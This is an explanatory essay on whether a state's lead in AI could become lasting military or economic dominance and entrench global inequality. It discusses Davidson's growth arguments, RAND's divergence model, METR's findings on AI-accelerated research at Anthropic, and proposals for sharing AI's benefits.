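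AI well short of superintelligence could win battles. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can detect them. Weisiger adds that armies copy and adapt quickly. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple nets.

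Weisiger also doubts that genius is worth as much in war as people assume. Germany's 1940 plan for defeating France, which looks brilliant in hindsight, could have ended with the German army cut off and encircled if the French and British had understood it sooner. AI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Pruet and colleagues give a reason to think better planning could sometimes matter a great deal, which is that some moves look attractive until one thinks many steps ahead. A side that could plan further ahead than its enemy could set traps the enemy had no way to recognise, so a modest improvement in planning might bring a sudden advantage.

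Coercion depends on will as well as strength. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not persuaded it to give up its own.

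Some strategists disagree, arguing that nuclear superiority gave states leverage in past crises such as Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes their reading of all four, and argues that weapons good for preventing an attack are not necessarily good for extracting concessions. None of these cases involved a state that could be confident of disarming its opponent, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if superintelligence made that possible.

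The closest precedent is the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government never did. The monopoly did not give Washington control of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet bomb, though the early bombs were few and crude. Pimpale recounts that Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, rejected a war against the Soviet Union because there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That might make a future leader less reluctant than Eisenhower.

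To dominate another country, a state would also have to keep control after winning the war. Most wars are limited, and the stronger side often stops because going further isn't worth it. In 1991, the US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army but left Saddam Hussein in power. Weisiger argues that the later American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan did not come from a lack of military power. Robot soldiers might make an occupation more acceptable to the occupier's voters, since fewer of their own soldiers would die, but they would not make the occupied population more willing to obey.

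This objection is strongest if the winning state wants to govern its rivals. Under Pimpale's narrower definition, the winner would only have to stop them from building competing AI. It could do that by destroying chip factories and data centres from a distance, repeatedly if necessary, without occupying any cities. The failures in Iraq and Afghanistan are weak evidence about such a campaign. The main deterrent would be the threat of nuclear retaliation, and a leader could ignore that threat only by trusting an untested attack to prevent the retaliation.

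## Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance

A state that could not disarm its rivals might still outgrow them. If one country came to produce 99% of the world's output, it could outspend all the others on weapons, research or anything else without ever having attacked them. Tom Davidson examines whether AI makes this possible in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and calls his answer tentative. RAND has since published a mathematical model of how a lead in AGI might turn into economic dominance. In both, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

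### How a larger economy could pull away

Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years in recent history. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this steady growth once it can do physical as well as mental work. A country can already use its income to build more machines, but not more workers. With AGI it could build both, because chips and robots would do the work. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up.

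Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The equation makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. (It is the case r = 2 in Ord's model.) Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first the larger one grows by 2% a year and the smaller one by 1%.

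| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. New technologies have sometimes slowed growth at first, while businesses paid to reorganise around them.

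### Trade and supply chains

Trade weakens the argument for any single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries trade with one another, they act as one economy three times its size and, by the same equation, would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

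Davidson thinks the United States might also achieve economic dominance alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. Britain is a mixed precedent, though, because its rise took generations and it lost its lead when Germany, the United States and others industrialised too.

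No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other foreign suppliers. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would still be on course to outgrow the rest.

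Whether a government would accept such a loss depends on how fast its economy is growing. Output that has fallen to a third of its earlier level must double about 1.6 times to recover. That would take 48 years at the historical pace, 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. The sacrifice is attractive only if growth is already explosive. Davidson expects the leader to decouple gradually instead, or to use the threat of decoupling to get better terms.

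His example also assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose one-third of theirs, the leader's share falls to 43% and the others can then outgrow it. A country that relied on foreign chip factories could easily be in this position.

### Whether rivals could copy the leader

The objection that worries Davidson most is diffusion, in which countries behind the technological frontier copy what others had to invent. This helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States. AI has spread in the same way so far. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Physical products would also be hard to protect, since a rival would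 need to take apart only one robot to learn how to copy it.

Suppose American companies develop AGI. They could supply almost unlimited expertise, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. An American AI system might therefore show German workers how to use existing German machines to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might even keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

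Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest only if it worked hard to block diffusion and accepted a lower income for a time. He thinks the most likely candidate is a US-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A China-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also be willing to make its own country poorer to gain dominance.

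Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that diffusion would fall sharply without any such effort, because spying, leaking and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader makes 100 years of ordinary progress in a year, a rival that takes a year to copy a product will end up with one that is a century out of date. There would also be fewer people to leak secrets once AI did the research. He thinks that with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

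Davidson answered that rivals would have AI as well. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should also speed up copying, which is easier because the copier starts with clues. If copying sped up as much as inventing, the rival in the example would need less than four days. The dispute is therefore mostly about how good the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo believes a six-month lag during an intelligence explosion could leave the follower's AI around 100 times slower at research. Davidson accepts that this might be too slow, but expects the follower to get equally good AI once the explosion slows down.

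By then the leader might have built an unbeatable number of factories and robots, or it might hardly have started. If both countries' industrial capital grows at the same steady rate, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times as much capital as its rival when capital doubles every year, and 64 times as much when it doubles every month. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, falling as technology improves.

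The same arithmetic applies to a single company. Davidson supposes that an AI company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If that capital doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If it doubled every year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. The company would also need to work with suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months to work with the runner-up.

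### What could make dominance last, or break it

Davidson considers whether a winning bloc would hold together. In one example, 100 people each control 1% of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep the bloc together, and that a single country would have less trouble because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

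An economic lead could also disappear once the leader runs out of things to invent, because other countries would eventually catch up. The leader could make its lead permanent by using it to claim something others can't copy, such as energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. This assumes that other countries would let it, and Davidson deliberately leaves out military resistance.

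That omission matters most for nuclear powers. As Sam Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson, a nuclear power keeps its weapons even when a rival's economy outgrows its own, and the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's.

Kokotajlo raises a different doubt, that economic measures could show the change too late. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not clearly speed up until the nineteenth century. A state could likewise gain a decisive advantage from AI while its growth figures still looked ordinary.

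### How RAND models the contest

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that keeps widening until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter, whereas an ordinary first-mover advantage is a head start that may disappear. A decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and it could still end if conditions changed.

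The model compares a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks four gaps between them: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), their hardware (h), and their other capital per person (κ). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so a gap of zero means they are equal. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

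where α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good, its deployment of AI gives it three times as much effective labour, and both sides have equal capital. The leader's income is then 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times the follower's. The higher income pays for more capital, and once capital has fully adjusted the ratio reaches 6.

Hardware does not appear in this formula, but it limits how much AI a country can deploy. While both sides have enough hardware, and after any initial head start has faded, the technology and deployment gaps change each year as follows:

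change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

If λx is negative, a technology gap shrinks on its own as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster the larger it gets, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. λz is the equivalent parameter for deployment, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

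Even if both gaps tend to close by themselves, β and ρ can keep them growing. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. This "flywheel" overcomes the tendency to catch up when

βρ > λxλz

RAND's own examples show how much the outcome can vary.

| RAND's example | βρ | λxλz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04 | The gap keeps growing |
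| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | −0.15 × −0.15 = 0.0225 | The gap stays limited |

The "stable gap" example meets the flywheel condition but does not run away, because the leader runs short of hardware. It can then learn only from the AI it has the chips to run. The gap keeps growing only if the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough, which in the simpler version of the model requires

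βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself. In the stable example, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead fades slowly. In the flywheel example, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead grows despite the shortage. Scarce hardware can therefore protect a follower for a while, but later shut the follower out if the leader can afford to buy much more hardware.

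### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs also varied the leader's head start, from three months to two years, and how quickly investment responds.

In roughly 20% of runs, the two incomes tended towards equality. In 39 to 62%, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. So about four-fifths of runs favour the leader in principle, but in many of them the lead is small enough that voters might barely notice it.

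The model measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were a hundred times China's, the American economy would be roughly 25 times as large as China's.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these took about ten years on average to get there. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware and only two on the flywheel alone. The flywheel often started the process, but the leader usually ran short of hardware before the gap became extreme.

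Sytsma then tested whether two policies could still prevent lasting dominance if the follower adopted them when the leader was already five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's computing power and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the strongest version of each.

| Policy | Explosion: extreme gap avoided | Average delay otherwise | No explosion: extreme gap avoided | Average delay otherwise |
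|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Strong denial works better against an explosion if it starts earlier, but even then it prevents an extreme gap only about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results for the slower cases suggest the opposite, since strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial begun at the same point. There are only about 80 slower cases, so the percentages are rough.

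It is also hard to see how a follower could deny hardware to its rival. American export controls on chips are a leader's attempt to hold back a follower, but in the model a country with a fifth of its rival's income has to restrict the rival's supply. The follower might manage this if it controlled an essential material or had powerful allies, but the model does not include alliances or the costs of retaliation.

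### Why the results are not probabilities

RAND's percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions it tested, and should not be read as a forecast. The simulation treats every value in a range as equally likely, so the choice of range can largely determine the result. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it lies above zero. Because λz is negative, any λx above zero meets the flywheel condition. This range alone therefore guaranteed that about five-eighths of the simulations would diverge.

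It is possible to remove some of this effect by looking at the two groups separately. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them reached a hundredfold gap, or 78%. Only 82 of the other 1,500 did, or 5.5%, and more than half of those 1,500 tended towards equality. If p is the chance that technology gaps feed on themselves, then

chance of a hundredfold gap ≈ 0.78p + 0.055(1 − p)

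Someone who thinks p is 10% should therefore get a chance of about 13%, and someone who accepts RAND's 62.5% should get 51%. Both results still rely on RAND's ranges for the other parameters, several of which have no supporting evidence. The ranges for β and ρ, for instance, run from zero to one.

The upper limit for λx is based on guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, or doubles every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times faster, adding three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, the limit would be about 0.2. This fraction is an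 input to the model, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about it.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, and the model keeps λx constant for 20 years. Chinese models trail by seven months on average, so a follower would probably have automated research long before the 20 years were up. The units don't match either, because the formula measures how fast a gap widens each year, while λx measures how fast it widens in proportion to its present size. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. RAND's upper limit is too low for smaller gaps and too high for larger ones.

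The model also makes the important simplifying assumptions that AGI can replace human workers completely and that it does what its owners want. It treats catching up as equally easy at every distance, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that correcting this would turn some cases of endless divergence into very large but finite gaps. The model can still be used to identify which facts would matter, most importantly whether AI has begun to speed up AI research in a way that widens the leader's lead.

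### Whether the feedback has begun

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR access to data on its training runs, computing power and unreleased models for 11 weeks between mid-August and late October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

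Faster AI progress does not prove that AI caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a change in how companies built AI. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the new speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. Its researchers saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times.

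People still run the research at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that it would soon do more by itself. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and the company as a whole had sped up far less. In his own analysis, METR's Thomas Kwa explains how the employees' estimate and the smaller company-wide speedup could both be true. If AI speeds up only coding, other work becomes the bottleneck. A researcher who spends half the day coding and half on work that AI can't speed up can get at most twice as much done, even if the coding takes no time.

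METR's estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily judge, since METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. Davidson thought blocking diffusion would take a large government effort, but here a company voluntarily blocked some of it, keeping the information from its American competitors as well as from China.

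On balance, METR's findings make it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research at one leading company. This speed-up may be enough to make λx positive. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI made progress 1.8 times as fast. Substituting that for RAND's fourfold speed-up, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.4, or about 0.14, compared with 0.1 in RAND's example of an intelligence explosion. The comparison is rough because METR measured overall progress, while the formula covers only software, which must have sped up by more.

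But the formula gives this answer only if no rival has a similar speed-up, and one probably will. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Chinese laboratories are automating their research too. If the leader cuts the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can handle to double from 7.2 months to 3.6, and a follower does the same seven months later, the follower's disadvantage grows from twofold to almost fourfold during those months and then stops growing. The gap keeps widening only if the leader keeps getting faster.

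There are some signs that AI R&D is accelerating. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists estimates of Anthropic's speed-up that rose within weeks from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9. But the last figure is higher partly because METR added data from newer, unreleased models, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is larger than the difference between the three figures.

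The slower route in RAND's model, through income and hardware, is easier to observe. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The companies spend much of this revenue on more computing power. But the revenue is still small compared with the American economy, and the feedback loop in RAND's model depends on national income. The figures therefore show that companies are reinvesting heavily, but not that the United States is pulling away from China.

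If the feedback already favoured the United States, its lead over China should be growing. Public comparisons give conflicting results on whether it is, and a widening gap could take months to appear in them, because the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included.

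## Whether one state's dominance would entrench global inequality

Most people live in neither the United States nor China. If either country pulled far ahead of everyone else, the rest of the world would depend on how it used its lead, and some people fear that poor countries would then stay poor permanently.

AI could affect several kinds of inequality in different ways. Countries differ in income and in whether their governments can refuse another state's terms and still manage. Inequality could also grow within the dominant state if a few people controlled the AI while everyone else lost influence.

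An inequality is *entrenched* if it cannot close without the dominant state's consent. Today's income gaps are huge, but few are entrenched in this sense. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), average incomes barely differed between regions in 1800, but the industrialised countries were far ahead by 1900. Japan, South Korea and China later made up much of the distance by adopting technology invented elsewhere. They needed foreign customers, but if one rich country had refused to trade with them, they could have sold to another.

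A poor country can also grow richer while falling further behind rich ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. One reason, according to the OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), is that poor countries have few knowledge-intensive services for AI to improve. In an optimistic ten-year scenario from a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, AI raises output by 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in low-income countries.

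Everyone gains in that scenario. But if one country's income per person is 200 times another's and they grow by those percentages, the richer country gains 400 times as much money per person, and the income ratio rises from 200 to 205. These forecasts assume modest gains in productivity, so they are poor evidence about what AGI would do.

### How big a hundredfold gap would be

Incomes in Singapore are already nearly 200 times those in Afghanistan, according to UNDP, but a hundredfold gap between large powers would be new. A chart in Davidson's essay for Forethought puts income per person in 2022 at about $52,000 in the United States, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India. The American figure is less than three times China's and about seven times India's.

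Suppose the leader in Sytsma's model starts level with its rival and becomes 100 times richer than it over 20 years. A rival that grew by 2% a year would end up almost 50% richer than it began, but still 100 times poorer than the leader. A country that started seven times poorer than the leader, like India, and fell behind at the same rate would end up 700 times poorer.

The model has only two sides, though, and the follower is a rival that the leader may want to hold back. It does not cover a country like Malawi, which has no AI industry and threatens nobody. The leader might let such a country buy its AI, and that country might then do better than the leader's rival.

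### Who receives the income from AI

Suppose a Kenyan call centre with foreign customers pays its workers $1 million a year and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $300,000 a year. The owner saves $700,000. If the owner is Kenyan, Kenya as a whole loses only the $300,000 that now goes abroad, and it comes out ahead if the workers find other jobs worth more than $300,000 a year in total. If the owner is foreign, Kenya loses the full $1 million a year until the workers find other jobs.

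*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how inequality among a country's residents may fall when income from capital and AI goes abroad, because some of the biggest winners live elsewhere. The country would look more equal in national statistics but have less money to spend.

Owners in two countries hold most AI hardware. According to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that countries that rent chips from abroad have much less to tax than countries with their own chips and AI companies.

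People in poor countries also use AI less. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives these figures for ChatGPT in April 2025:

| Countries | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

The table leaves out people who use Chinese models and is more than a year old. A broader count shows a smaller gap. The overview of UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, the full report behind the article, puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Those countries have more than 80% of the world's people, so by this count a person in a rich country is only about twice as likely to use AI as one in a developing country. The poorest countries are much further behind. In many of them, about 5% of people use AI, compared with two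 in three in some rich economies.

Within developing countries, the benefits of AI go to few people. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured how concentrated the value is across occupations, using Anthropic's data on how people in each country use its Claude models. Developing economies score close to 1, meaning a small group of professionals gets nearly all the value, while high-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5. Claude's users may not be typical, since a farmer who asks a free chatbot about crop disease does not appear in Anthropic's data.

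Fan and Nguyen value the working time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion a year. AI companies receive only what their customers pay, and the customers keep the rest of the benefit. How much they keep depends on whether several companies compete or one can set the price.

### Countries that live by selling labour

Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and back offices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may close off this route. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies in rich countries would have less reason to send work abroad if they could automate it cheaply at home.

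AI has not yet caused large-scale job losses in developing countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

But some of the jobs at risk bring in foreign money, so losing them may do more harm than losing the same number of other jobs. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of the UNDP report, lists Viet Nam and the Philippines among countries that face job losses without the public funds to cushion them. Much of the work in poor countries is manual, so AI that can control robots cheaply would threaten far more of it than today's chatbots do.

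AI can reduce a country's income even if it replaces no workers there. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, measured how exposed jobs are to AI in 141 countries. Tajikistan's exposure is below average, but money sent home by workers in Russia makes up 37% of its economy. Including those workers' jobs raises Tajikistan's exposure above average.

Borrowing may become more expensive too. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, model a period in which advanced economies adopt AI first, capital becomes more expensive, and growth in poorer economies initially suffers. They expect the divergence to be temporary but possibly long-lasting. In their model, poorer countries eventually adopt AI, but a dominant state might not allow that.

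### Dependence on AI that others can cut off

A low-income country's government can buy less, and depending on foreign AI also makes it harder for that government to refuse the supplying country's demands. If a hospital rents an AI model over the internet, it loses access as soon as the supplier or the supplier's government ends the service. It could keep using a downloaded model for as long as its computers last, but it would eventually need new chips.

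Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Governments can also cut these states off from chips. The American licence rule of November 2026 targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it also gives American officials a say over what Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries can build.

States may follow their supplier's lead without being threatened. The World Bank cites an earlier case, the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on genetically modified organisms. States with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower or stayed out. The Bank sees a similar pattern in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain programme, whose members tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, though some may have joined only because they expected to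 profit.

Poor countries might try to use their own resources to bargain. Several have minerals that chipmakers need, but most cannot process them, and a country that sells only ore has little leverage. Many also produce large amounts of data, but the data are scattered across government agencies and languages.

Building everything at home is usually too expensive, and it does not end the dependence, because a national data centre still needs foreign chips and software. The World Bank warns of a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that builds its own system shrinks the global market and raises costs for all of them. It recommends using several suppliers, relying on open models and bargaining in groups. This advice is sensible while there are several suppliers, but it would be much less useful if a single state dominated.

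### Rules and unclaimed resources

The leading state's AI products can set standards for other countries without anyone voting on them. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), models trained mostly on data from elsewhere become the standard that these countries have to use. In Nigeria, for example, a medical AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Nigerian developers can correct such a tool if they can modify the model, but if they can only rent it, they have to ask its owner to make the change.

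A dominant state could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson's examples for Forethought include the high seas, patents and solar energy in space. A country whose AI made most of the world's inventions could patent them, but patents expire, and they work abroad only if foreign governments enforce them. A poor country could ignore the patents unless it depended on their owner for something else.

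Energy in space differs from the other advantages because nobody can copy it. Capturing it is the most likely of them to entrench global inequality, but it also has the least evidence behind it, since no country is close to doing it.

### Power inside the dominant state

Citizens of the winning country might not share in its success. In Sytsma's model, labour keeps the same share of national income, but "labour" includes AI. As AI replaces workers, the wages they would have earned go to the AI's owners, so average income could rise a hundredfold while most people gained nothing.

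Less powerful AI could have similar effects on a smaller scale. Che and colleagues find that highly skilled workers gain more than others, and that older people who own assets gain at the expense of younger people who live on wages. Governments can correct this through taxes and benefits, but only if the people who control the AI let them.

Ordinary people have some power over their rulers because governments need workers and taxpayers. A general strike is a much weaker threat when machines do the work. Governments funded by oil already need their taxpayers less. Norway has stayed democratic with plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, so strong institutions may have to exist before the money arrives.

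Power could end up with either companies or officials. According to Segal, private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also thinks the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. A government could respond by taking control of the laboratories, but then whoever ran the government would control the same AI.

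People in other countries have reason to care how concentrated power becomes inside the leading state, because the more concentrated it is, the more easily that state can keep others behind. Competing American companies would want to sell to foreigners, but a small group that had seized power could forbid those sales.

### Why poor countries might catch up

Technology now reaches poor countries much sooner than it used to. They began using the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich countries did, according to the World Bank. The delay fell to 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But poor countries still use new technologies much less than rich countries do, even when they adopt them early.

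Cheap and open-weight models, many of them Chinese, help most. A country can adapt one for a tiny fraction of the cost of building a frontier model. Developers have made SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia and Latam-GPT for Latin America. AI advice can also be useful to people who have never used a computer. Some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana saved as much as $560 each by changing their plans after receiving AI weather forecasts.

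People still need electricity to use a free model, along with an internet connection or at least a decent phone. According to the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, many households in low-income countries have to choose between a 5 GB data package and essentials such as health care. Open models may also become harder to get, because their share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

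Trade also gives the leader a reason to let others grow, as Davidson's example of German factories illustrates. If the US banned its companies from selling AI abroad, Chinese companies could take their customers. The US government promotes exports of American AI systems for this reason, while China finances networks and data centres through its Digital Silk Road.

These are good reasons to doubt that today's American lead will entrench inequality, but weaker reasons to doubt that dominance would. A state that had shut down its rivals' AI programmes would not lose customers to them, and it could stop the release of open models. Once it had enough robots and raw materials of its own, it would also need to trade less. Open models and competition are mostly reasons to think that no state will become dominant, not that dominance would be harmless.

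### Promises to share

Sharing wealth could cost a dominant state very little. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Giving each of them $1,000 a year would cost $700 billion, or about 2.3% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. If that economy grew tenfold, the cost would fall to 0.23%.

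Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to share the benefits of AI. Rich countries could share what is needed to build it, such as chips and data, or access to finished systems, or the money it earns.

- **Treaty.** *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project to build advanced AI, with a mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among all the countries that sign.
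- **Company pledges.** Under a "windfall clause", AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.
- **Taxes on use.** A token tax charges for each unit of text an AI system processes. Countries that use AI but don't build it could then raise some revenue from it.
- **Shares.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would let investors from all over the world own part of the companies building AGI. People with no savings could not buy shares, and one reader objected that the plan would hand a huge windfall to a small group.

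All these proposals face the same commitment problem. A country makes its promise while it still needs something from others, such as chipmaking machines, minerals or an agreement not to race. After it becomes dominant, it no longer needs those things, and nobody can punish it for breaking its word. Other countries can foresee this, so they may refuse a deal that would have made everyone better off.

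*The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum post, cites Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances. Russia, one of the states that gave those assurances, later invaded. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it gave up less than people often suppose, but the assurances still failed to protect it.

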